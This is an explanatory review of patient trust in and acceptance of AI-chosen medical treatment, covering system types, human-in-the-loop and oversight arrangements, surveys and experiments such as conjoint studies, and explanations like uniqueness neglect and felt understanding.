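# Acceptance of AI-Chosen Medical Treatment: Patient Trust and the Physician's Role

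## What does it mean for an AI to choose a treatment?

An AI-chosen treatment is a drug, dose or other treatment that software selects for a patient, whether or not a clinician must approve it first. In the 1970s, a program called MYCIN recommended antibiotics using hand-written rules. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) counts it among the first major attempts to use AI in healthcare. Software for choosing treatments now ranges from risk calculators to programs that talk with patients. Utah has had an AI programme for renewing prescriptions since early 2026 (AP, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), and in October the state approved an AI that writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

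Treatment is still a small part of medical AI research. Rokach sorted 8,532 AI-related trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found that 3,828 concerned diagnosis and only 768 concerned treatment recommendations. Language models did most of the sorting, so the counts are approximate.

Whether patients accept an AI's choice of treatment is a separate question from whether the choice is good, because patients can trust a bad system or refuse a good one.

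### Diagnosis and treatment

A diagnosis is a claim about the patient's body. Choosing a treatment requires both a diagnosis and some view of what the patient wants.

Suppose a 58-year-old bus driver has blood pressure averaging 136/84 over several visits and a 9% risk of cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. Under the 2025 US guideline, doctors start drugs at 130/80 or above if the PREVENT risk calculator gives a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, according to epocrates' *New hypertension guideline calls for earlier treatment and team-based care* (2025). She therefore qualifies for a drug, but the American College of Cardiology's summary of the guideline (2025) lists several first-line classes: thiazide-type diuretics, long-acting calcium channel blockers, and ACE inhibitors or the related ARBs. Diuretics make people urinate more, which is inconvenient for a bus driver. Calcium channel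 blockers can make the ankles swell, and ACE inhibitors can cause a dry cough. Her doctor can't tell from these measurements which drug she would mind least, or whether she would rather spend six months losing weight before she takes anything.

(The diagnosis has some convention in it too. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning implementation of a guideline based decision support system*, a trial in Chinese clinics, counted untreated people as hypertensive only from 140/90. The bus driver would not have had the condition.)

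A distinction made by the health researcher John Wennberg fits her case. According to *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, he separated "effective" care, which has strong evidence behind it and which every suitable patient should get, from "preference-sensitive" care, where two or more approaches are valid and the best one depends on how the patient values the risks and benefits. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* raises the possibility that every decision is preference-sensitive, since a patient can always choose to do nothing, though some decisions clearly are more so than others. Treating a broken hip, for example, doesn't require a long talk about values.

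Surgery for an enlarged prostate is an example of treatment chosen without accounting for the patient's preferences. In the early 1980s the rate of surgery varied widely between regions of the US, and *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* traces the variation to the differing theories of local urologists, whose advice patients usually followed. Later studies showed that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual dysfunction much more often than doctors had realised. On average, patients wanted fewer operations than they were getting. Software trained on those urologists' records would have learned their preferences as well as their skill.

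### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of system follows fixed rules. Programmers turn a guideline into if-then statements, so the same inputs always give the same output and a reader can trace how the system reached it. The system that Song and colleagues tested works this way. It recommends a drug class and a dose based on the patient's blood pressure, current drugs, side effects and contraindications, but it gives no recommendation for patients with coronary artery disease, chronic kidney disease or heart failure.

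Statistical prediction models use the records of earlier patients to estimate how likely an outcome is for a patient with given characteristics. PREVENT is one such model, and an estimate that reaches the 7.5% threshold is a reason to treat. Hu, Huerta and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized hypertension treatment recommendations by a data-driven model*, used the records of 42,752 people at Boston Medical Center to build models that go beyond prediction and recommend a class of blood-pressure drug for each patient.

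Other systems learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, from sequences of past treatments and their results. They use reinforcement learning, in which the software searches for the actions that bring the highest total "reward", a number the designers define. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Lee and Park, 2022) derives a policy for blood-pressure drugs from data on 14,934 Korean patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a policy for insulin doses, learned from data on 5,228 patients.

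A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can converse and write recommendations in ordinary language. The user types in the patient's details and gets back a plan, even though no one has written a rule for that case. Gürses, Tezcan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management*, did this for 100 newly diagnosed patients using ChatGPT-4, which was by then an old model. Metzger, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI*, asked twelve AI products for a plan to treat more severe hypertension.

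Developers also combine these approaches. The US research agency ARPA-H is paying several teams to develop AI agents for people with heart failure. In the design from one team, Updoc, a conversational AI talks to the patient, but a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the AI proposes against approved protocols before it takes effect.

Whatever the kind, the values have to come from somewhere. In a rule-based system they come from the committee that wrote the guideline. In a learned policy they sit in the reward, and Oh and colleagues print theirs in full. In simplified notation it is

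reward = W × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)(1 − d₄)(1 − d₅) − C

where W is the sum of money that a year in perfect health is worth, each d is the fraction of that worth lost to one factor (complications, age, years with diabetes, blood pressure, body mass index), and C is the cost of the drug. The software then scores each drug in each state of health by adding the immediate reward to a discounted value for the best choice available in the state that follows. A dearer drug has to buy enough health to pay for itself. A cough or a swollen ankle has no term in the formula, and neither does the bus driver's opinion of them. This is a reasonable way to plan for a population, but it answers the question of what she wants with an average that other studies supplied.

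### Who decides

Writers on AI use "human in the loop" to mean very different things. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human roles by what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision results, the human is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead but the human could have stopped or changed it, the human is a "switch" and is on the loop. Suppose the software picks amlodipine, a common calcium channel blocker, for the bus driver at 5 mg a day. Her prescription can then take four routes.

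**The AI advises and the clinician decides.** Here the software is clinical decision support, which means it provides information or a recommendation for someone else's decision. The doctor sees amlodipine suggested beside the readings in the record. The doctor then sees the patient, hears about the bus route, and prescribes amlodipine or something else. The software's choice takes effect only if both the doctor and the patient accept it.

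Song and colleagues tested roughly this arrangement in 94 Chinese primary care practices with about 12,000 patients. Doctors had to open the recommendation before they prescribed. If they departed from it, a pop-up alert reminded them to adjust the prescription, and if they still refused, the researchers collected their reasons. Doctor and patient still made the final choice, but this process put some pressure on doctors to follow the recommendation. Treatment matched the guideline at 77.8% of visits in practices with the software and at 62.2% in the others. The upper blood pressure number fell by an extra 1.6 mm Hg in practices with the software, a much smaller effect. The software and the algorithm that graded the prescriptions were based on the same national guideline, so the higher match rate mostly shows that doctors followed that guideline more often. The change in blood pressure is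 a better measure of how much patients benefited.

**The AI decides and the clinician approves.** The software now fills in the whole prescription and puts it in a queue. The doctor sees whatever summary the screen shows, perhaps with no patient in the room, and approves or rejects the prescription. Nothing reaches the pharmacy without that approval, so by Baum and Laux's test the doctor is as much in the loop as before. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording billing codes for AI services, revised in May 2026, does not separate the two cases either. Its lowest level of autonomous software covers any recommendation that a physician must judge and then implement or reject.

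A doctor given a suggestion still has to work out what to prescribe, while a doctor given a finished prescription looks for a reason to reject it, and won't find one if the summary leaves out the bus route. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal position may differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system, and the value of a human check often depends on that. Other definitions require more than a gate. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) describes the human in the loop as someone who keeps primary decision-making authority. A doctor who approves sixty prescriptions in an hour is certainly a gate, but can hardly be said to keep that authority.

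**AI acts, clinician monitors.** The clinician is now "on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while the clinician watches it, handles exceptions and can intervene. The software sends the prescription to the pharmacy, and the clinician sees it as one line among many on a screen. If the clinician does nothing, whether because they agree or because another patient needs attention, the bus driver gets amlodipine. The AMA distinguishes two versions. In one, an alert or similar means gives the physician a reasonable chance to cancel the action before it happens. In the other, the software starts treatment and continues until a physician intervenes. With a daily tablet, the clinician may have hours to call the pharmacy, but with automatic insulin dosing they can realistically judge only the results over time.

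Much then depends on escalation, in which the AI system hands a case to a human clinician. If the bus driver's next reading is 190/115, or a blood test points to kidney disease, the system should pass her to a clinician. The rule for escalation largely determines which patients a clinician looks at closely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring together with intervention when needed, and warns that bad designs make people responsible for harm they have no real means to prevent. A clinician with four hundred lines on the screen may be in that position.

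**AI acts, people review only aggregate results.** Nobody on the clinical side looks at the bus driver's prescription. A month later, a review team sees what share of the thousands of patients on software-chosen drugs reached their target and how many fainted. The team can change the rules, retrain the model or shut it down, which protects later patients, but only the pharmacist or the driver herself can still stop her own tablets. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It can reveal problems that no single case shows, such as worse results in one group of patients or a slow decline in accuracy. The timing of the review matters more than its form. If the team held back each batch of prescriptions until it had looked them over, Baum and Laux would no longer class this as after-the-fact review, because someone could still stop a decision before it took effect.

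Systems that act without approval of each step are rare in research so far. Rokach found 184 trials of them among the 8,532, and 125 of those were about controlling blood glucose. Through its *ADVOCATE* programme, ARPA-H is seeking more such systems, in this case agents that adjust heart patients' medication autonomously. A second AI would monitor the agents after deployment, so part of what human reviewers see would come from a machine.

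One product can also use several arrangements at once. A clinic might require approval for the bus driver's first prescription, let the software raise the dose while a clinician monitors it, and review blood test reminders only in a monthly report. Calling such a product "human in the loop" therefore conveys little unless one specifies which decision the term refers to.

### Acceptance, trust and adherence

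Patients can refuse in all four arrangements, and researchers measure their response in three ways that are easy to confuse. Acceptance is willingness to receive or follow a recommendation, stated in a survey or shown in behaviour. Trust is a patient's belief that a doctor or system is competent and acts in the patient's interest. Adherence is taking a treatment as recommended.

Suppose the bus driver thinks the clinic uses the software to save money on doctors, and doubts that it serves her interests. She takes the tablet every morning because her father died of a stroke and the next appointment with a human is eleven weeks away. Her adherence is perfect, though she has almost no trust in the software. A colleague of hers thinks the system is excellent and would say so in any survey, but the pharmacy closes before his shift ends, and a month later he still hasn't collected his prescription.

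Adherence is the easiest of these to measure, at least roughly. A common measure is the medication possession ratio: the days' supply a patient has obtained, divided by the days in the period, times 100. Someone who collects a 60-day supply over 90 days scores 67%. The ratio measures supply, so it doesn't show whether patients took the tablets, or why. Oh and colleagues report average ratios above 61% for men and 66% for women on the drugs their model recommended, and they take this as a sign that patients complied with the recommendations. But the records cover 2003 to 2013, when doctors prescribed the drugs and nobody offered these patients an AI's choice to accept or refuse.

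The Chinese trial has a milder form of the same problem. Song and colleagues encouraged doctors to discuss the software's suggestion with patients, but did not tell patients which group their practice was in. Some patients may well have unknowingly taken a drug that the software chose, and their blood pressure readings do not show whether they would have agreed had they known.

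## How many patients would accept an AI's treatment advice?

In surveys, the share of people who say they would accept an AI's treatment advice ranges from about one in twenty to more than half, depending on what the AI would do and whether a doctor stays involved. A more useful starting point is therefore what makes people more willing to accept it, which experiments can measure fairly well.

### Choosing between two visits

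For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults from December 2024 to January 2025. Respondents imagined visiting a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at the clinic photographs the rash, and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents saw two versions of this visit side by side, chose the one they preferred, and said how much they would trust each diagnosis. Each person did this six times, for a total of 36,000 imagined visits.

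The researchers drew six features of each visit at random: how well the AI performs, whether a clinician is present, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the AI, whether the Mayo Clinic has certified it, whether the local hospital has certified it, and what is known about its training data. This is called a conjoint experiment, and the random draw is what isolates a single feature. Visits with a clinician and visits without one are alike, on average, in everything else, so a simple subtraction gives the effect of the clinician:

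effect = (share of visits with a clinician that people chose) − (share of visits without a clinician that people chose)

Asking people directly whether it matters that a doctor is present would work less well than a conjoint experiment, because they can say yes without giving anything up. In the experiment, they sometimes have to accept a less accurate AI to get the doctor.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
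| --- | --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information on data | +11.9 |
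| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | +7.8 |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information on data | No clear difference |

Bracic and colleagues write that people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, by which they mean 18.4 percentage points. People had to pick one visit from each pair, so an average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. A clinician's presence raised that chance from about 41% to about 59%, a relative increase of about 45%. These figures understate the preference, because in roughly half the pairs both visits or neither would have included a clinician. Where only one visit did, the figures imply that people chose it about 68% of the time.

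The researchers' conclusion that the AI's performance mattered most depends on their starting point, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly buy. Improving an AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds another 13.4 points to acceptance, which is less than a clinician adds.

Every visit in the experiment involved AI and nobody could decline, so the results can't show how many people would accept AI. It is also unclear why people chose the clinician. Bracic and colleagues meant the clinician to represent oversight of the AI, but participants were told only that one was present, and some may just have wanted a human to talk to.

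### What a label can change

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recruited 340 US patients from a volunteer registry and showed them labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. The labels differed in whether they included regulatory approval, whether they included a statement that the patient's own health care provider verifies the results, and whether the accuracy figures were high or low.

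In one part of the study, patients read labels one at a time and rated how likely they would be to use the device. Zhu and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios: 1.73 for a mention of regulatory approval, 1.59 for high rather than low performance, and 1.47 for a mention of provider oversight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a patient has a 60% chance of saying they would be at least somewhat likely to use the device, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A mention of approval multiplies those odds by 1.73, to about 2.6, which raises the chance from 60% to 72%. High performance would instead raise it to 70%, and provider oversight to 69%.

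Differences this small are weak evidence of which piece of information matters most, and the ranking changed with the method. In the other part of the study, the same patients chose between pairs of labels, much as in the rash experiment. When they picked the device they would be more likely to use, provider oversight had the largest effect, at 17.9 percentage points, and regulatory approval ranked fourth, at 13.3. When they picked the device they would trust more, approval had the largest effect, at 19.3 points, and oversight added 15.5. So patients' trust in a device and their willingness to use it can depend on somewhat different information.

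The averages also combine age groups that responded differently. Mentioning provider oversight raised acceptance by 30 points among people aged 55 or over, and by 13 or 14 points in the younger groups. Since older people tend to get more prescriptions, a survey of mostly young adults could badly understate how much a doctor's involvement matters to the patients who take the most medicines.

Across all the labels, 72% of answers were "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to use the device. The share would probably be lower among patients in general, because almost four in five participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the instructions for the pairs part were to imagine that their own provider had recommended such a device.

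### With the doctor, or instead of the doctor

Few experiments have compared treatment advice from a physician, a physician using AI, and AI alone. *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence* (Soellner and Koenigstorfer, 2021) did so with 452 people in the US, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants imagined that a mole had changed and turned out to be skin cancer. In the scenario, a physician, a physician using AI, or an automated AI tool assessed them and recommended a treatment. The treatment was always a topical therapy plus oral medication, so any difference in participants' answers came from who or what had recommended it.

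People who got the advice from the AI alone were less inclined to follow it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That gap is modest, and a lower average rating doesn't mean patients would refuse the treatment. There was no significant difference between the physician and the physician using AI. People were more inclined to follow the physician using AI than the AI alone when the cancer was at stage 0, but not at stage 2, where one might expect them to want a human more. With only about 75 people in each group, this difference between stages may well be due to chance.

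*Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier US experiment, run in January and February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. The 2,675 adults who took part imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and chose between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where a nurse drew blood and a machine did all the analysis. Insurance would pay for only one. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic.

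The split is surprisingly even, but 47.1% is not a neutral baseline because the researchers were also testing ways of making AI more attractive. Many respondents had read something in its favour, such as that it was free of racial bias. Two of these additions came from the patient's primary care doctor. The odds of choosing the AI rose by 48% if the doctor said that studies had proven it more accurate than specialists, and by 25% if the doctor presented the AI clinic as the usual recommendation, with appointments already available. Whether the disease was leukaemia or sleep apnoea made no significant difference.

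Robertson and colleagues had first interviewed 24 patients in Arizona. Most of them preferred an oncologist even after hearing that the AI was more accurate, and nearly all said they would rely heavily on their own physician to guide the choice. A doctor's recommendation can thus increase acceptance of an AI even if the doctor hasn't checked anything it does.

### People who are already ill

Most of the respondents described so far were members of the public imagining they were ill. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Just over half were in radiology departments. Staff handed out the questionnaire or left it in waiting rooms, so the sample includes only patients who chose to fill it in.

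When patients rated how much they trusted an AI to give accurate information about their response to therapy, 41.8% answered "much" or "very much", 39% "medium", and 19% "little" or "very little". Trusting an AI to report how a treatment is going takes less trust than letting it choose the treatment. On another item, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, and about 30% disagreed.

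Busch and colleagues also asked hospital patients who should make a diagnosis if the AI and doctors were about equally accurate. Here 72.9% wanted the two to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 4.4% wanted the AI alone, and 6.6% wanted doctors alone. By contrast, 47.1% chose the AI clinic in Robertson and colleagues' study. The studies differ in country and year, but also in the options they offered. Robertson and colleagues made people choose between a doctor and an AI, while the hospital patients could have both, which most people choose when they can.

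Sicker patients trusted AI less. Among those who rated their health as very good, 50.4% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those who rated it as very poor. The second group had only 196 people, but its members are the most likely to face such a decision soon.

Patients can also support AI in general but object to its role in treatment. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports a survey in which 64% of respondents favoured using AI in healthcare and 53% thought it would be safe. Yet 50% thought that you can't trust a computer to make medical decisions, and only 23% took the opposite view. Most respondents (71%) wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI.

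The survey closest to a real treatment choice concerns prostate cancer. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor the cancer with repeated tests, and patients may delay treatment for years or avoid it entirely. Staying on surveillance is a preference-sensitive decision because patients must weigh the worry of living with cancer against the side effects of treatment. Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, surveyed 110 men on active surveillance in November and December 2025. The men imagined that a doctor had found them eligible for both treatment and continued surveillance, and that an AI then recommended one of the two.

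None of the men would fully accept the AI's advice to have treatment, and three would fully accept its advice to continue surveillance. But only five rejected the treatment advice outright, and only four would not consider the surveillance advice. Most often, the men said they would take the recommendation into account and then consult a provider or do more research. On a ten-point scale, the median trust rating was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare.

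The zero is less striking than it looks, because Chai and colleagues did not test the same scenario with a urologist giving the advice. Many men would also want a second opinion before a surgeon removed their prostate. Both options in the scenario were medically suitable, so the AI could not propose anything a doctor had ruled out. The study recruited men mainly through an online newsletter for surveillance patients, run by one of the co-authors, with an estimated response rate of 5.5%. These readers are probably better informed than most patients and more used to looking things up for themselves.

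### What the 2026 polls found

National polls have larger and more representative samples, but they usually include only one question on the subject, and the answers vary greatly with its wording.

The most favourable recent result comes from Gallup. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported on 13 November that more than half of US adults would be comfortable with AI deciding on their diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could check and override its decisions. On the same day, Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported that patients were more comfortable with such decisions than doctors were, again provided that human oversight remained. The override condition is loose, since it covers both a doctor who approves every prescription and a clinician who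 has four hundred prescriptions on a screen and could in theory stop any one of them.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that the public is open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally wants human review. When Pew asked how people would feel if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, 60% said they would be uncomfortable, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). This and the Gallup result can both be right because "relied on" suggests that the doctor has handed these decisions to AI, while Gallup's question included the condition that a clinician could take back control.

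Among Pew's respondents, 47% also expected AI to make relations between patients and doctors worse, while 10% expected it to make them better. In a separate Pew report from August, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Kikuchi (2026) found that 72% consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care.

*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure, reporting in October that one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. That figure covers every use from typing up notes to choosing a drug, so some people who weren't comfortable may have been thinking of drug choice and would accept AI note-taking.

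It is unclear whether acceptance is rising. Vaidya reports that patients are getting more comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions. But HealthDay (2026) reported that 42% of people polled for Ohio State University's medical centre were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The poll surveyed 1,007 people from 16 to 20 January 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the ten-point fall is unlikely to be noise if the earlier poll was of similar size. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief informatics officer, attributed the fall to the usual hype cycle and expected openness to recover over the next two to five years. Attitudes may have recovered during 2026, but two polls with different questions can't establish that.

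### Imagined diagnoses and real treatments

Most of this evidence concerns diagnosis, including the examples of the rash, the smartwatch, and the choice between a specialist and an AI clinic. The national polls tend to combine "diagnosis and treatment" in a single question, so it is unclear which one people were reacting to.

In an experiment run between December 2023 and February 2024, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, gave 3,030 people in Germany two short descriptions of a hospital AI, one for diagnosis and one for planning treatment. On a scale from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), the average was 4.3 for diagnosis and 4.4 for treatment. Much the same factors affected people's opinions in both cases. Opinion of the AI's use in diagnosis improved by 0.70 points if it made wrong decisions less often than doctors,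 and worsened by 0.78 if it made them more often.

This is some reassurance that findings on diagnosis carry over to treatment, but everyone read both descriptions one after the other, and they were worded similarly, which makes similar answers more likely. Neither description offered an actual treatment with side effects that a patient might mind. The bus driver's objection to a diuretic is unrelated to whether the AI read her blood pressure correctly, and asking her a general question about AI in hospitals would not reveal it.

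The German results also suggest what kind of human involvement people may want. Opinion worsened by 0.41 points when the AI made decisions independently and told patients itself, compared with an AI that left the decisions to doctors. It worsened by 0.86 points when doctors could neither trace the AI's decisions nor monitored it, compared with an AI that was traceable and constantly monitored. People might therefore care more about someone watching the system than about a doctor making each decision. But Kühne and colleagues changed traceability and monitoring together, so the effect of each is unknown.

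Hypothetical choices leave out most of what a real choice involves. In the rash experiment, all visits cost the same, no one had to wait, and a table listed the AI's performance and approvals. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients rarely get such information. A real patient may have to choose between seeing an AI today and a doctor in eleven weeks, with only one of them free. She may also never learn that an AI was involved. Surveys can't show how many people will do what they said they would, whether that was to follow the AI's advice or refuse it.

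Some evidence suggests that people use AI more readily than they endorse it. In the Ohio State poll, only 42% were open to AI as part of their care, but 51% said they had used it to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. A quarter said they had used it to compare treatment options or help make a treatment decision. These figures are self-reported, and an "important decision" may have been whether to see a doctor at all. A clinic could get a better answer by offering patients a choice between an AI and a physician, with the real waits and prices, then counting who chose the AI and who was still taking the tablets six months later, but none of these studies did that.

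## Why do people reject AI advice, or trust it too much?

Patients who reject an AI that performs as well as a doctor must object to something other than its results. Psychologists have proposed that patients expect a machine to overlook what is unique about them, want someone to hold responsible, don't understand how the machine works, or want empathy. Each idea has some experimental support. But in other experiments, people readily trust AI advice that doctors rate as poor, so a general dislike of machines can't fully explain why patients reject it.

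### The fear of being treated as an average case

The best-known explanation for why people reject AI advice is uniqueness neglect, the belief that an algorithm will overlook what is different about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who considered themselves more unique resisted medical AI more. They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups a third variable explains, and found that concern about being overlooked partly explained people's preference for a human.

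In further experiments, the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was framed as personalised, when people judged care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The result for other people is the most informative, because anyone who simply thought the AI was bad at medicine would presumably not want it for a stranger either. The result with a human decision-maker is less informative, because a human also gives patients someone to blame and talk to.

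Longoni and colleagues overstated their findings when they wrote that people resisted AI even when it outperformed the human. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined the three experiments behind that claim, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning indifference. Average ratings favoured the computer, at 4.64 to 5.25 when it was slightly more accurate than the human and 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much more accurate. People favoured a superior computer less strongly than they favoured a superior human, but accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the alternative was a human or a computer.

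A later test supported only part of the theory. In *Effects of algorithm accuracy, convenience, and sense of uniqueness on choice of medical provider* (Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead, 2021), 172 people imagined having a suspicious mole. They could wait for a doctor who was right 90% of the time, or immediately use an AI device that gave a diagnosis and a prescription. People who feared that the device would overlook something unique about them were less willing to use it, but how unique participants felt made no difference. If the wait for the doctor was two hours or more, many people chose the device even when it was less accurate.

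So people who fear that a machine would overlook their case are more likely to refuse its advice, but the fear may not come from a sense of being special. It is also hard to separate from general distrust. Someone who already distrusts a machine will probably agree that it would overlook her case, and a correlation between the two answers doesn't show which came first.

The fear may be justified. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) argues that data-driven medicine can systematically disregard a patient's psychological makeup, habits and preferences, and calls this "personality neglect bias". The Korean blood-pressure model is an example, because it has no term for a cough or a swollen ankle.

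### Someone to hold responsible

*More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026), a national survey experiment on family doctor services in China, varied how much of the work an AI did. People's intention to seek care was fairly stable while the AI's role was small, but dropped sharply once the AI became the main decision-maker. Presenting the AI as a specifically medical system made the drop smaller. The paper interprets the result as partly due to patients wanting to see who is in charge and accountable.

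That is plausible, but uniqueness neglect would produce much the same pattern, because a doctor who makes the decision can also notice what is unusual about the patient. A better test is whether adding a physician to the AI restores trust, and the evidence is mixed. Longoni and colleagues found no resistance when the AI only supported a human's decision. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, got a different result when they had 249 Chinese undergraduates read an online consultation with an autonomous AI, an AI working with a human physician, or a human physician. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, which covered accepting the diagnosis, following the treatment advice and taking the medication, the human scored 4.78, the AI with a physician 4.39, and the AI alone 4.34.

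The students may not have noticed much difference between the two AI versions. When Guo and Chen asked them to what extent the consultation came from an autonomous AI, their answers for the AI with a physician were much closer to those for the AI alone than to those for the human. Patients also can't tell from a phrase such as "human-involved AI" which human will answer for a mistake. To isolate the effect of responsibility, an experiment would have to keep the physician's work the same and change only who is answerable for the result, and none of these experiments did.

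### Not understanding the machine

At one large public hospital in western China, a robot prepares infusions, the drugs and nutrients that patients receive through a vein. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust*, asked 200 patients there whether pharmacists or the robot should prepare theirs. They told the patients that neither option cost anything, that they would not meet whoever did the work, and that both performed about the same. Of the 200 patients, 187 chose pharmacists and 13 chose the robot. Average trust was 5.07 out of 7 for pharmacists and 3.95 for robots.

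Even a slight preference for humans would produce this near-unanimous result, because Gong and colleagues had removed every other reason to choose. A patient who would gladly accept the robot's infusion to go home an hour earlier would still be among the 187. The result is also hard to explain by uniqueness neglect, since a robot that mixes what a doctor prescribed has little about the patient to overlook.

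Gong and colleagues think people trust pharmacists more than robots because they feel they understand pharmacists better. In an online experiment with 130 people, participants rated their understanding at 5.24 out of 7 for pharmacists and 4.41 for robots. On a quiz about how the preparation works, they got an average of 1.14 of three questions right about pharmacists and 0.95 about robots. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give an average of 1, which suggests they knew practically nothing about either. Trust was 0.97 points lower for robots, and the difference in felt understanding accounted for 0.61 points of that in the mediation analysis.

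Having to explain something can weaken this feeling of understanding. When Gong and colleagues asked another 130 people to describe the preparation in detail, their sense of understanding the pharmacists' work fell from 5.65 to 4.51, while their sense of understanding the robot's stayed at about 3.3. About half of the original gap remained, so the illusion explains only part of it. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) had already reported a similar pattern for medical decisions. In its five experiments with 2,699 people, participants found algorithms hard to understand and overestimated how well they understood doctors.

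An explanation can make people feel that they understand a medical robot better, but the evidence that it also raises trust is weaker. In Gong and colleagues' last experiment, some people read a consent form about how their infusion was prepared. The form raised ratings of how well people felt they understood the robot from 3.72 to 5.19, but had no clear effect on the ratings for pharmacists. Gong and colleagues inferred the effect on trust from a mediation model and did not report a direct comparison of trust with and without the form. They also suggest that hospitals could simply assure patients that an explanation is available, because this belief alone may make people feel that they understand. Hospitals that did this could raise trust without giving patients the explanation itself.

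Guo and Chen's students read two versions of their consultation, a brief one with a diagnosis and treatment options and a longer one that added the reasons for both. Persuasiveness rose from 4.07 to 4.94 with the longer version, about twice the gap between the human and the AI, and ratings improved for all three kinds of consultation. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity, because everyone read the longer version second, or from the extra detail.

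### Empathy and embarrassment

When people judge the text itself, they usually rate AI messages as more caring, which is evidence against the idea that they reject AI because it seems cold. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four of them. Text from language models scored about one standard deviation higher than the comparison text, which is a large difference. In one large study, raters judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathetic, against 4.6% of physicians' replies. The review included no randomised trials and no study that followed trust over time. Busy physicians answering messages are also less warm than they can be, which may exaggerate the difference.

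Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people scenarios in which a patient received medical advice. Everyone saw the same information, but some believed it came from a physician, some from an AI, and some from a physician with an AI. People rated the advice as less empathetic if they thought an AI was involved, even alongside a physician. In Guo and Chen's experiment, the human and the AI scored about the same for empathy in the brief consultation, but with the explanation the human scored 5.08 and the AI 4.59, although the scripts differed only in the stated source. People seem to value a caring message at least partly because another person meant it.

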